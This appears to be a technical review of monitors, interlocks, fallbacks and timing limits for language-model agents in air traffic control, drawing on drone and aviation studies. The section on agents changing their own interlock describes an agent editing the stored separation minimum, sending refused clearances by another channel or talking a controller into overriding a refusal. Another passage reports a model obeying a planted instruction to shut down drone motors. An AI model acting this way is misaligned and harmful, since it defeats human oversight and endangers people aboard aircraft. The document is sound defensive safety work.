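Suppose the position errors for A and B are at most 0.25 miles each. The horizontal minimum then rises from 5 to 5.5 miles. A and B close 15 miles during A's 60-second climb, so the climb must begin before their measured distance falls to 20.5 miles. That happens 78 seconds into the encounter, only two seconds earlier than the deadline without position errors.

The example leaves the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet. Above 5,000 feet, Tekaslan and colleagues allow for a height error of 210 feet per aircraft. Adding this error for both aircraft would raise the minimum to 1,420 feet, and the monitor would reject every climb to the next level. The official minima already depend on the quality of the radar, so designers have to work out which errors the minima cover and avoid counting them twice.

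The next case adds aircraft C, which is flying west at 36,000 feet and 450 knots, directly towards A and 50 miles away. The model proposes that A start climbing at 30 seconds. A would be level at 36,000 feet at 90 seconds, with B still 17.5 miles away, so the climb passes the test for A and B. But A would then be at C's height, and the two would be 5.5 miles apart at 178 seconds, so the interlock blocks the clearance.

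A monitor that predicted only 160 seconds ahead, to the moment A and B pass each other, would allow the climb. At that moment A and C would be at the same height and 10 miles apart. They would reach the limit 18 seconds later, and no climb or descent would be fast enough to separate them in that time. A monitor that repeated its prediction every few seconds would detect the problem earlier, but A might already be halfway up, with B below it and C above.

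After the refusal, the fallback has to solve the original conflict. How long the monitor can leave matters to the model depends on which manoeuvre is available:

| Only manoeuvre available | Measured distance at the latest start | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A turns right by 20 degrees | 31.7 miles | 33 seconds |
| A climbs 1,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute | 20.5 miles | 78 seconds |
| B descends 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute | 13 miles | 108 seconds |

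These times do not allow for the radio call or the pilots' response. The error allowance shortens the time for the turn by 12 seconds, compared with two for the others, because a turn must begin much further out to gain the extra half-mile.

C is at 36,000 feet, so the climb is unavailable. B's descent to 34,000 feet gives the model the most time, but by 108 seconds onboard collision avoidance may already be giving the pilots instructions. A careful designer would have the fallback act well before then.

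### Clearing the way for an emergency landing

Tekaslan and colleagues developed their separation test for an aircraft that has lost engine power and must glide to a landing. Such an aircraft can't climb or wait, so their software leaves its path alone and moves the other aircraft. The system uses no language model, so it is an example of what a trusted monitor and fallback could look like.

The software tries changing an aircraft's speed, changing its height, lengthening its path and diverting it to a holding point, then chooses the least disruptive option that works. Aircraft still on the ground wait. If the software finds no solution within a second, it marks the conflict as unresolved.

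The evaluation used recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., and more than 900 simulated forced landings, over 140 hours of flight in all. The planner found a conflict-free glide path in 60 per cent of cases. The remaining cases produced 575 conflicts with other aircraft, and the software found a solution for every one. The slowest complete response took 5.7 seconds on a personal computer, including a second for sending data both ways.

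Tekaslan and colleagues report that 93.5 per cent of the advisories came at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict, a threshold from an industry standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Judging by their counts, this covers the 418 advisories to aircraft in flight, 27 of which missed the threshold. All the speed changes met it, but only 84.5 per cent of the altitude changes did, and the shortest warning was 7.7 seconds. At 1,000 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs less than 130 feet in that time, even if its pilots respond instantly.

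Solving all 575 conflicts is a strong result, but a system that fails once in 200 conflicts could plausibly do the same. The solutions are calculated paths, and only selected examples went through a detailed flight simulation. The method needs every aircraft to share its intended route and accept instructions by data link. Tekaslan and colleagues say that detect-and-avoid systems are still necessary for aircraft that deviate from their plans.

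### Correcting a drone's data or overriding its actions

Interlocks are built on the assumption that overriding a bad action makes the system safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested this assumption on delivery drones with unreliable satellite navigation and found that overriding did not help.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning flew each simulated drone and could speed it up, slow it down or hold its speed. About 65 drones flew in each run, and two drones within 100 metres of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. The simulated interference could shift a drone's position by up to 60 metres along each axis and its speed by up to 2 metres a second, always in the direction that best concealed the danger.

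Zongo and Wei compared two filters. Both start by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the measurements. The observation filter gives this pessimistic picture to the controller and lets it choose. The action filter leaves the controller's data alone but overrides its choice if the choice fails a safety test. For two drones, the test uses a score:

h = d² − D² + α(r · v)

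Here d is the distance between the drones and D is 100 metres. The term r · v is negative when the drones are approaching each other, and α sets the weight given to their closing speed. An action passes if the score one second later is at least 80 per cent of its present value. If the controller's action fails, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes.

The action filter made no measurable difference to the number of near mid-air collisions. The observation filter cut the average across all levels of interference from 0.24 to 0.02 per run:

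| Interference (0 to 1) | Unfiltered data | Pessimistic data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

With good navigation, the observation filter seems to have increased near mid-air collisions, from two in 100 runs (0.02) to eight in 100 (0.08). With counts this small, the increase could be partly chance.

Zongo and Wei think the action filter failed because it checks only one second ahead. The controller had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over a longer period, and the filter interrupted them. Giving more weight to closing speed made the filter intervene earlier, and at the highest weight the drones did worse than with no filter.

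They also point out that an action filter may still suit a safety case better, because it can come with a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the controller. The observation filter's effectiveness depends on how the controller responds to the data. But the action filter's guarantee requires the drones to start with a positive score. It also relies on a prediction that changes only one drone's speed, although all the drones in the simulation were adjusting theirs.

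The experiment is a good reason to simulate a whole air traffic control manoeuvre, as in the example with C, instead of testing one step. Developers could also put the pessimistic distance in the language model's prompt. It is unknown whether this would help, because the drones had learned to avoid each other over millions of training interactions, and a general-purpose language model has not had that training.

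### Mallard as a fallback

Mallard, the rules-based planner that Kent and colleagues describe, already tests whole manoeuvres on the principle of "simulate before you commit". Every few seconds it simulates the sector up to an hour ahead, varying the wind and how quickly pilots respond. If it finds conflicts, it takes the earliest and tries standard solutions in a fixed order. For a head-on encounter like A and B's, it first tries moving both aircraft into parallel lanes.

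The lane spacing is based on the same arithmetic as the separation test. The lanes are 7 miles apart, and the navigation standard requires each aircraft to stay within a mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in different lanes. If either aircraft strays further than a mile, the spacing no longer guarantees those 5 miles.

Mallard also requires a plan to stay safe for 15 minutes if the radio fails and the aircraft receive no further instructions. This requirement suits runtime assurance particularly well. If the sector meets it before a language model takes over, a refused or late clearance does no immediate harm, because leaving the aircraft alone is a safe fallback. A and B are already well past the point where leaving them alone is safe.

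Mallard is not very simple for a fallback, though. If a solution causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too, up to three levels deep, then backs up and tries another solution. With five solutions to try at each level, there could be 125 combinations, and the software has to simulate the whole sector repeatedly as it searches. Kent and colleagues give no computing times or failure rates, and they have tested only a small number of simplified scenarios. The design also assumes that the airspace has fixed lanes and that aircraft obey their clearances.

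When the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues count using this fallback as a failure in their tests, but for runtime assurance it is the most important part of the system because it is the last resort. Somebody would have to prove that unoccupied levels are always within reach.

### Bad data behind every check

The error bounds protect against ordinary inaccuracy, but interference with satellite navigation could put B's reported position 1.5 miles from its true one. The interlock could then approve a turn that makes A and B pass 6 miles apart on the screen but 4.5 miles apart in reality. This is a common-cause failure, like a callsign attached to the wrong track, because the same error can make both the premise check and the fallback fail.

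Moving the safety rules out of the language model doesn't solve the problem of bad input data. The drone system in *PEACE* (2026) checks its constraints outside the model, but a series of bad perception snapshots can still produce a bad plan that the lower-level recovery mechanisms can't correct. Kent and colleagues likewise say that poor data would carry through to Mallard's decisions.

Radar doesn't depend on satellite navigation, so it can serve as the independent source. If the radar and satellite positions differ by more than the error bounds allow, the monitor should widen the bounds or stop relying on that track.

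The monitor's software can also be a shared weakness. Two computers running the same program protect against a hardware fault, but a programming error will affect both. *GURU* (2026), which uses verified algorithms to back up learned agents, cites experience from nuclear plants. The main concern there about shared weaknesses is faults common to identical copies, and the established defence is to build the second version differently.

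### Refusals that never end

In ordinary software, refusing an action usually leaves things as they were. The monitor in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tries each command on a copy of its world model and cancels the effects, so a refused command changes nothing. But aircraft keep moving, so over ten refusals at five-second intervals, A and B would get 12.5 miles closer, and by then it would be too late for the 20-degree turn.

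Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the interlock will pass an unsafe clearance. If it wrongly passes one unsafe clearance in 100, and its errors are unrelated, an agent that makes 20 different unsafe proposals has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

The software should therefore limit how many times the model can try. More importantly, the fallback has to take over at a fixed point, such as the distances in the table for A and B, even if the model is still generating an answer.

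### Fallbacks that cause a second conflict

The monitor must test the fallback against all the traffic, just as it tests the model's proposals, and it must do so before it needs the fallback. A fourth aircraft, D, at 34,000 feet could rule out B's descent, which otherwise looks like the best fallback. If it does, and C rules out the climb, only the turn is left, and the monitor has to take over at 31.7 miles.

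The software by Tekaslan and colleagues checks for secondary conflicts, but less strictly than air traffic control would require. When it moves an aircraft, it ensures that neither the aircraft's overall risk nor its worst-case risk from other traffic increases. If two aircraft were already too close, the solution may leave them that way. A fallback for a controlled sector would have to keep every pair of aircraft separated.

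### Refusing safe clearances

Larger error bounds make the interlock safer in theory, but they also make it block more instructions. Tekaslan and colleagues use bounds of up to a mile for the surrounding aircraft. If A and B each had a bound of one mile, the minimum separation would be 7 miles. The 20-degree turn gives only 6.9 miles even if A starts it at once, so the interlock would block it from the beginning of the encounter, although the measured positions might be accurate.

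Zongo and Wei's action filter overrode nearly every decision, with no gain in safety, when it was set for the worst possible interference but there was actually very little.

Better position data and better fallbacks can both reduce needless refusals. As Jäger and colleagues explain, a Simplex monitor can let the untrusted controller act only within the fallback's proven range of recovery. They propose having several fallbacks and choosing between them at run time. In the example, adding B's descent to A's turn as a fallback lets the monitor wait until 13 miles instead of 31.7, without weakening any safety limit. But each extra fallback adds software that must be verified.

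### Agents that can change their own interlock

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* limits its safety claim to systems in which every consequential action passes through the trusted interface. A language-model agent can break this condition unintentionally. An agent that can edit the file storing the separation minimum could change 5.5 miles to 0.5 while trying to clear a "configuration error". If it has a second way to message pilots, it could send a refused clearance that way.

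The interlock should therefore run on a separate computer, with limits that only authorised people can change, and the transmitter should accept clearances only from the interlock. The interlock also needs its own sources for all the data it uses in its calculations. If the model supplies A's climb rate as 2,000 feet a minute instead of the correct 1,000, the interlock will approve a climb that starts 30 seconds too late, even though nobody has changed its code.

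People can still override the interlock, and will sometimes need to, because a faulty one could block the only safe instruction. The agent's one indirect way around the interlock is to give a busy controller a plausible reason to override a correct refusal. The controller should therefore see the interlock's reason, such as "A and C at 36,000 feet, 5.5 miles apart in 178 seconds", before reading anything the model has written.

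## Timing limits

The interlock allows A's climb only if it begins before the measured distance between A and B falls to 20.5 miles. The same clearance that solves the conflict at 30 miles is too late at 19. A separation agent can therefore err by being late, and a test with no time limit won't detect that error.

### Where the 78 seconds go

A and B close at 15 miles a minute, so they take 78 seconds to go from 40 miles apart to 20.5. Every stage before the climb has to fit into that time. The figures for these stages come from different studies.

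The first delay is in the aircraft position data. The FAA's en-route Mode S radars rotate once every 12 seconds, according to Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, so an aircraft's latest radar position is 6 seconds old on average and 12 seconds old just before the next one arrives. Aircraft that broadcast their own positions through a system called ADS-B usually do so about once a second, according to SKYbrary.

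The best recent figures for the model's reply time come from drones. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, timed eleven hosted models and found median decision times between 0.65 and 3.05 seconds per turn. Reading a drone's position took 0.13 seconds with one type of autopilot and 1.13 seconds with another. Their rule checks took 0.12 milliseconds per command. An interlock that has to search for a solution needs longer, and the forced-landing software by Tekaslan and colleagues took up to 5.7 seconds.

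People take much longer than any of this. In *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, Krauth, Gaume and colleagues cite a 1992 FAA simulation in which a prototype tool advised controllers on conflicts. Controllers typically issued a clearance 12 to 18 seconds after the alert, and the slowest 5 per cent took about 30 seconds or more.

*Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances* (Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 830,000 clearances from Swedish airspace. It measured the time from the issue of a clearance until the aircraft had completed 5 per cent of the change. The most common delay was about 11 seconds and the mean was 20.5 seconds, but some delays exceeded 60 seconds. Responses were slower at high altitudes, where A and B are flying. The mean excludes delays of more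 than 90 seconds, some of which probably occurred because pilots did not need to act at once. Pilots may respond faster to an instruction that sounds urgent.

| Stage | Ordinary case (seconds) | Slow case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance update | 6 | 12 |
| Prompt assembly | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model response | 3 | 10 |
| Checks | under 0.1 | 6 |
| Controller's approval | 15 | 30 |
| Transmission | included in the next row | 5 |
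| Pilots' response | 20.5 | 30 |
| **Total before the climb** | **about 45** | **94** |
| Manoeuvre | 60 | 60 |

The slow figure for pilots is a conservative value that ICAO has used in its collision risk models. The 5 seconds for the radio call is an assumption. The 10 seconds for the model combines a slow start with slow output, both measured on a busy server.

In the ordinary case, A starts to climb with 33 seconds to spare. In the slow case it starts 16 seconds late, with B 16.5 miles away. By the time the measured distance reaches 5.5 miles, A has climbed only about 730 feet.

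The 94-second figure has no probability attached, because "slow" means something different in each row. If the delays were unrelated and each of six stages were slow one time in twenty, at least one would be slow in more than a quarter of encounters, even though all six would rarely be slow together. A 60-second pilot response is enough to use up the spare 33 seconds on its own. The delays are probably related, because heavy traffic keeps the controller busy, fills the radio frequency and increases the number of requests to the model.

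The model accounts for only 3 of the 45 seconds, so a faster model would barely help in the ordinary case. Removing the controller's approval would save far more, cutting the slow case to 64 seconds, which fits within the time available. Designers will therefore be under pressure to drop the human check in the encounters where a mistake is hardest to correct.

### Conflicts noticed late

If nobody notices the conflict until A and B are 25 miles apart, the climb must begin within 18 seconds, and the pilots' average response alone takes longer than that. The 20-degree turn is no longer possible either.

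B can still descend at 2,000 feet a minute if it starts within 48 seconds, before the measured distance falls to 13 miles. The ordinary chain takes 45 seconds, so it just fits. But the last minute before collision begins after 40 seconds, so onboard collision avoidance may already be instructing B's pilots when they come to act on the clearance. A fallback that skips both the model and the approval takes only about 27 seconds, for the radar update and the pilots' response, so B starts descending before the last minute begins.

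| Distance when noticed | Time left to start A's climb | Ordinary chain (45 seconds) | Slow chain (94 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 miles | 818 seconds | Fits | Fits |
| 40 miles | 78 seconds | Fits | 16 seconds too long |
| 25 miles | 18 seconds | 27 seconds too long | 76 seconds too long |

A language model is fast enough for traffic planning, where a reply can safely take several minutes. It is also fast enough for tactical control at the normal 15-minute horizon, where even the slow chain could run eight times before the climb had to start. A designer who allows time for the slow chain would stop consulting the model once A and B were within 44 miles of each other, and so would not consult it in the encounter at 40 miles.

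Language-model agents cannot meet the timing limits of onboard collision avoidance. TCAS assumes that pilots respond within five seconds, and a typical model reply would take more than one and a half times that long. Some small models reply much faster, but a reply occasionally takes ten seconds, and there is no further safety layer after collision avoidance to handle the delay.

### Slow replies and queues

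A model's reply time has several parts:

reply time = W + P + n × d

W is the wait in the server's queue, and P is the time to process the prompt. The model then produces n tokens, each taking time d. For a remote model, the network adds further delay.

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) measured these delays for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one graphics processor. Each token took 13.8 milliseconds under the lightest load and 66.5 under the heaviest. A 20-token clearance therefore takes 0.3 to 1.3 seconds to write. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens first adds 14 to 67 seconds, which could use up most of A's 78 seconds.

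With the longest prompts, about 32,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was under a second for all three models. The slowest 1 per cent of replies took at least 6 to 8.7 seconds to begin, depending on the model, or 8 to 95 times the median. An agent that handles 1,000 clearances a day would have about ten such delays.

Delays also rose abruptly with the number of users. The median wait for the first token was 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users and 12 seconds with 500. Olympio and colleagues did not test any number in between, so they can't say where the jump occurs. They suspect that a memory shortage and a growing queue caused it, but did not measure either directly.

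If a server receives 100 requests a minute and completes 95, its queue grows by five requests each minute. A new request waits about 3 seconds after one minute, 32 seconds after ten minutes and over 3 minutes after an hour, so a one-minute test would show only a slight delay.

Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) found this effect in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, comparing vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Near the server's capacity limit, a difference of about 4 per cent in the rate of completed requests was enough to explain a large difference in waiting time, which grew with the length of the test.

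Much of the original performance gap between vLLM and SGLang came from one setting, which controls how the server processes long prompts. A server can process a long prompt all at once, which pauses other users' replies, or in chunks between their tokens. With the default settings, vLLM's median wait for a first token was up to 64 times SGLang's. Using chunks in both programs removed 78 per cent of the gap in capacity at the load where that gap was largest. The defaults depend on the hardware and the software version, and newer versions of vLLM have changed theirs. A provider could therefore change how long an agent's slowest replies take through a routine software update, without changing the model.

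### Outages and limits on response time

A language model sometimes fails to reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported raised error rates on 23 February 2026 that lasted about an hour and a half after its first notice. Its *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists the government service and the interface that other companies' software uses among the affected services. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (Anthropic, 2026) records a 46-minute incident on 4 May that affected two models at once. Some requests may have succeeded during both incidents. Even so, a second model from the same provider is a poor backup, and a fallback has to do more than resolve one conflict, because it must run the whole sector until the service returns.

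Paying for dedicated capacity can reduce queueing delays. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports that response times varied less on dedicated machines than on shared ones, but the customer pays for idle time as well as use. Running the model locally avoids delays from the network and other customers' traffic, but the hardware has to be fast enough. On a consumer laptop, Ramos Silva and Burke recorded median decision times between 14.5 and 35.3 seconds.

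Local models still need a deadline. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) describes a system in which software outside the model handles late replies. Its developers ran three local Llama 3 models 300 times each and set each model's deadline at its slowest reply, which was 186 milliseconds for the small model, 250 for the medium and 613 for the large. Some replies in the driving tests still missed these deadlines.

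Some later replies can be expected to take longer than a measured maximum. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next reply will be slower than all 300 earlier ones is 1 in 301, or about three times a day for an agent handling 1,000 clearances a day. A proven maximum would require fixed hardware and limits on the length of prompts and replies and on the number of requests waiting in the queue. It would not show whether the replies were correct.

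### Drones that couldn't keep time

Even a fast model may act at the wrong moment because it cannot track how much time has passed. Ramos Silva and Burke examined this in flights of real quadcopters. Their software gives a language model 98 tools for flying a drone, such as taking off or reading its position, and records the time of every call. They audited 35 sessions whose instructions contained 36 timing demands, such as hovering for ten seconds. The models met 19 of these demands, held for too short a time in 6 cases, and held too long or missed an explicit time limit in the other 11.

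The results were no better in simulation, where 110 flights had the same instruction to hold steady for "about ten seconds". Only 26 came within two seconds of that. The holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds.

Ramos Silva and Burke explain the errors by the way the models pass time. A language model does nothing between one reply and the next, and these models had no clock to read and no tool for waiting. All they could do was call another tool, usually one that read the drone's position, and guess how long that had taken:

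length of hold ≈ number of calls × time per call

The same model could check the drone's position about once a second with one autopilot but only every 2.2 seconds with the other, so the same instruction produced holds that were too short on one drone and too long on the other. In nine of the simulated flights, the model wrote that it would wait ten seconds and issued the command that ended the wait in the same message, so no time could pass.

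A correct command can fail because it arrives less than a second late, as happened in one real drone flight. A slow reasoning model had to pick a direction by rolling an imaginary die, move the drone one metre that way and land it. The model chose the right command, but the drone was overheating and losing height, and it landed on its own 0.67 seconds before the command arrived. The software rejected the move because the drone was already on the ground.

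Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a model can guarantee a minimum wait but not a deadline. In all five flights where the instructions gave a minimum and told the model to keep checking the drone until the time had passed, it waited long enough. It missed both deadlines it was given. This is a very small sample, and both deadlines were shorter than the time the model needed for a single decision and action, so it would often meet a looser one. The conclusion still holds because nothing limits how long the model's next reply will take.

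Resolving a conflict depends on deadlines, although a minimum wait has some uses in air traffic control, such as keeping one aircraft level until another has passed.

### Training under a clock

Most agents learn their tasks in simulations that pause while they think. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three computer games that do not pause. Each game advances after the model has produced a set number of tokens, and uses a default move if the model has not answered by then.

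In game tests by Wen and colleagues, agents that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with plenty of time, but 0.05 under the tightest limit. In one game, a snake crashed into a wall because the agent was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. Agents restricted to quick answers kept up with the game, but their scores fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. When a fast model ran alongside a slow one and could read its unfinished reasoning, the pair scored 0.58 under the tightest limit, but this requires running two models.

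Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with time limits. They gradually tightened the limits and gave the model new observations while it was still reasoning. When the limit fell from 400 to 50 tokens per step, their model lost 18 per cent of its score on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on a new one, while a model trained without time limits lost at least 97 per cent.

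Both studies used simple games and fairly weak models, so their scores are limited evidence of how a current model would handle traffic. The outdated plan is the more worrying result, since A and B get 5 miles closer during 20 seconds of reasoning. Giving the model fresh data while it reasons would help with this. Training can make late answers less common but can't eliminate them.

### Putting the clock outside the model

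The simplest remedy is to let ordinary software keep the time. In four of the simulated drone flights, the model happened to use a tool that waits up to ten seconds for a message before returning. Five of the six calls lasted between 10.008 and 10.010 seconds, but the model's reply time added to the delay, so all four flights were among the longest tenth of holds. The scheduler therefore has to start the next action itself instead of leaving that to the model.

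Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add a proper waiting tool and a time stamp on every reading. They have already shown the advantage of storing a whole flight plan outside the model's program. A drone completed a 37.8-minute survey although the program commanding it, a fixed script, was disconnected for four minutes. When language models supervised the same kind of mission, six of nine attempts failed. Storing the plan this way adds trusted software that has to be verified, and someone has to spell out the plan in advance.

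### Expiry times on commands

A command can also include an expiry time, which software calculates by working backwards from the last safe moment to act. A's climb must begin by 78 seconds. If the radio call takes 5 seconds and the pilots may need 30 to begin the climb, the transmitter should block the clearance after 43 seconds.

This rule rejects some good clearances. Pilots who took the average 20.5 seconds to respond would still start climbing in time if the clearance went out at 55 seconds. Allowing less time for pilots to respond would keep those clearances but let through more climbs that start late.

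An expiry time also has no effect once the controller has spoken the clearance. If A's pilots are slow, the clearance can become unsafe while they are reading it back. The software therefore has to monitor whether the climb starts and have another instruction ready in case it doesn't. The computers' clocks must also be synchronized, since an error of 10 seconds would move the limit by 2.5 miles.

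### Acting on silence

An expired clearance leaves A and B flying towards each other, so the system needs a timer that starts the fallback if no usable answer has arrived. Suppose the fallback is for B to descend, and the designer wants the descent under way by 100 seconds, when the last minute begins. If the designer allows 35 seconds for the call and the pilots' response, the timer must go off at 65 seconds.

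From then on, the software must discard anything the model sends. Otherwise, a late reply could clear A down to 34,000 feet just after the fallback has sent B there.

A short timer interrupts some models that would have succeeded. During the drone flights, a safety timer cancelled one attempt by the slow reasoning model after 40 seconds on the ground, and the model completed the same task on its next attempt.

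### Short answers and prepared plans

Telling the model to answer at once saves time, but can make it less safe as well as less accurate. Ramos Silva and Burke tested whether models would obey a malicious instruction planted in their task. Grok 4.20 shut down the simulated drone's motors in all ten trials with its reasoning switched off, but refused every time with reasoning switched on. This is only one model, but the result suggests that developers should repeat their safety tests in the short-answer mode.

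Cutting off a long answer partway is worse than asking for a short one. When Wen and colleagues cut off a reasoning model partway through its answers, it usually produced no move and scored 0.01, while a model built for quick answers scored 0.39.

The other way to save time is to do the reasoning early. While A and B are still 100 miles apart, the model could prepare a climb, a turn and a descent, and the software could later send whichever one still passed its checks. The 78 seconds would then no longer include waiting for the model's reply, but a sector with 20 aircraft has 190 pairs, and most of the plans would never be used. Plans also go out of date, as the snake's plan did, so the premise checks and the interlock have to run again just before transmission.

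A plan written as a short program can adapt to changes. Wen and colleagues had a model write such programs for their three games. The programs worked in the road-crossing game, where a simple rule is enough. In the other two games, the agent did worse with a program than when it chose moves directly. One of those games required it to guess what a partner would do next.

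## Coordination among several agents

A clearance can be correct and on time and still cause a collision if two agents separately clear aircraft A and B to the same level. Onboard collision avoidance systems solve the same problem with much less time available and without negotiation.

### One aircraft chooses first

Every aircraft's transponder, the radio unit that answers radar signals, has its own number, the Mode S address. When two equipped aircraft converge, the one with the lower address leads. Katz and colleagues explain that the leader selects its manoeuvre first and sends the other aircraft a message that rules out one direction. If the leader will climb, the message is "Do Not Climb". The follower can then choose any advisory in the downward direction, such as a descent or levelling off from a climb.

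A and B are at the same height, so two identical programs with the same data have no basis for choosing different directions. The address, a number that both already know, breaks the tie in one message, though it does not indicate which aircraft is better placed to climb.

The two aircraft could instead pool all their measurements and calculate the best pair of manoeuvres. This can produce better solutions, but it needs more communication and computing and becomes difficult when the data are very uncertain. TCAS and ACAS X both use the simpler method, so old and new systems can work together.

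Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts collision risk about 62-fold, instead of eightfold, when both aircraft carry it and both crews follow it.

The correct message depends on the manoeuvre. For climbs and descents, the two aircraft should always go opposite ways. For turns, two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way (both to the right, for example), while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way to it. When paths cross at an angle, the best choice is less obvious, so the version of ACAS X for large drones looks up its message in a precomputed table.

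The protocol also depends on pilots responding quickly. According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), ICAO expects pilots to respond within 5 seconds to a first resolution advisory and within 2.5 seconds to any later one.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, DHL Flight 611 and Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937, a Tupolev airliner, collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had told the DHL crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb. The DHL crew descended, but so did the Tupolev crew, because the air traffic controller had told them to. Smith and colleagues note that the aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS.

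*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the official investigation report. The Tupolev was already descending on the controller's instruction when its TCAS commanded a climb at 21:34:56. The controller repeated the instruction to descend at 21:35:03. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, 36 seconds after the command to climb.

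The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, since they chose opposite directions. The collision happened because a third party, the controller, gave an instruction outside their protocol, and it was unclear which instruction took precedence. The investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under current procedures, the controller must also let an aircraft carry out its advisory until the pilots report that they are clear of the conflict.

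Safe coordination therefore needs a fixed rule for whose instruction prevails, and everyone involved has to know it before the encounter begins, because thirty-six seconds is too short to work out who is in charge. A resolution advisory should override any clearance from a language-model agent, and the software that transmits the agent's clearances should enforce that rule. If A has an active advisory, the software should block any instruction to A to climb or descend, whatever the agent's reasons.

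The transmitter can only do this if it is informed of the advisory, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs to the controller. But TCAS also transmits its active advisory on a frequency that ground stations can receive, so the software doesn't have to wait for a busy crew to report it. The software can then focus on moving other traffic out of the way, because an aircraft following an advisory may leave its cleared level and enter another aircraft's.

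### Checking spoken instructions against procedure

Luvini and colleagues built a monitor that could detect this kind of clash. It uses a language model only to translate speech into data, and fixed rules decide whether anyone has broken a procedure.

Speech recognition software first writes out each radio call. The language model turns the text into a record, such as "controller instructs AZA545 to descend to flight level 120" (about 12,000 feet). Other software matches the callsign to an aircraft and puts the record on a single timeline with the aircraft's position and height. The monitor then tests the timeline against formulas based on ICAO procedures. One of them is

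G(descent instruction → F≤30 matching readback)

Here G means "at every point on the timeline" and F≤30 means "at some point within the next 30 seconds". So whenever the controller tells an aircraft to descend, its pilot must repeat the instruction within 30 seconds. Until the time is up, the monitor treats the question as undecided. Another formula covers the situation at Überlingen:

G(advisory active for aircraft a → no instruction to a to descend)

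When a formula fails, the monitor reports the broken rule and the observations that show the breach, so a controller can check the report.

Luvini and colleagues tested the system on three busy hours of recorded traffic at Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania. By listening to the audio and checking the flight tracks, they had found 12 violations, mostly faulty or missing readbacks. The results depended heavily on the language model. The counts below follow from the published rates:

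| Language model | Violations found, out of 12 | False alarms | Typical time per radio call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly | 11 | 3 | 1.6 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 7 | 2 | 38 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly | 8 | 6 | 0.3 seconds |

Luvini and colleagues propose the fastest model for live use, although it missed a third of the violations. Twelve violations at one airport are also too few to establish an error rate.

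Luvini and colleagues made 1,495 artificial cases by altering real events, for example by deleting a readback, and the monitor gave the expected verdict in all of them. This is good evidence that the software applies its formulas correctly, but it doesn't show that the formulas capture everything the procedures require. None of these cases involved a resolution advisory.

The advisory rules were tested on the Überlingen collision. The monitor reported at 21:35:01 that the Tupolev was descending against its advisory, 31 seconds before the collision. It reported the controller's second descent instruction at 21:35:03.

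The first alert would have come only two seconds before that second instruction, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the controller from giving it. But 29 seconds remained, enough for a controller to tell the crew to follow TCAS and for the crew to start climbing. It is less certain that the monitor would have raised the alert in live traffic, because the replay used cockpit data from the investigation, and a monitor on the ground would need to receive the advisory as it happened.

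### Free conversation between agents

Developers often coordinate language-model agents by letting them talk to each other. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) examines what could go wrong when several agents share chat rooms with the operators of a nuclear power plant. One agent might watch the alarms, another look up procedures, and a third challenge weak conclusions. The agents can read plant data, but only people operate the plant.

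The paper is a design analysis and reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how often these failures occur or how well the proposed controls work. Four of the failures would matter just as much in air traffic control:

| Failure | Cause | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Stale snapshot | The plant changes while an agent is composing its answer | Time stamps, freshness checks and cancellation of outdated answers |
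| False consensus | Agents adopt each other's conclusions without checking the evidence | A reviewer agent, tables that tie each claim to its evidence, and a stated level of uncertainty |
| Silence taken as assent | An agent has timed out or never received the message | Explicit "pass" messages, and a display of each agent's status and last update |
| Conflicting authority | Several agents make incompatible recommendations | Limits on each role, a ranking of sources, rules for escalation, and a human who owns the decision |

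A pass message states why an agent has nothing to add, such as having no relevant news or the question falling outside its role. Suppose aircraft A's agent asks whether anyone objects to A climbing, and aircraft B's agent doesn't reply. B's agent may have no objection, or its server may have failed. A should climb only after a positive answer from every agent whose aircraft the climb affects.

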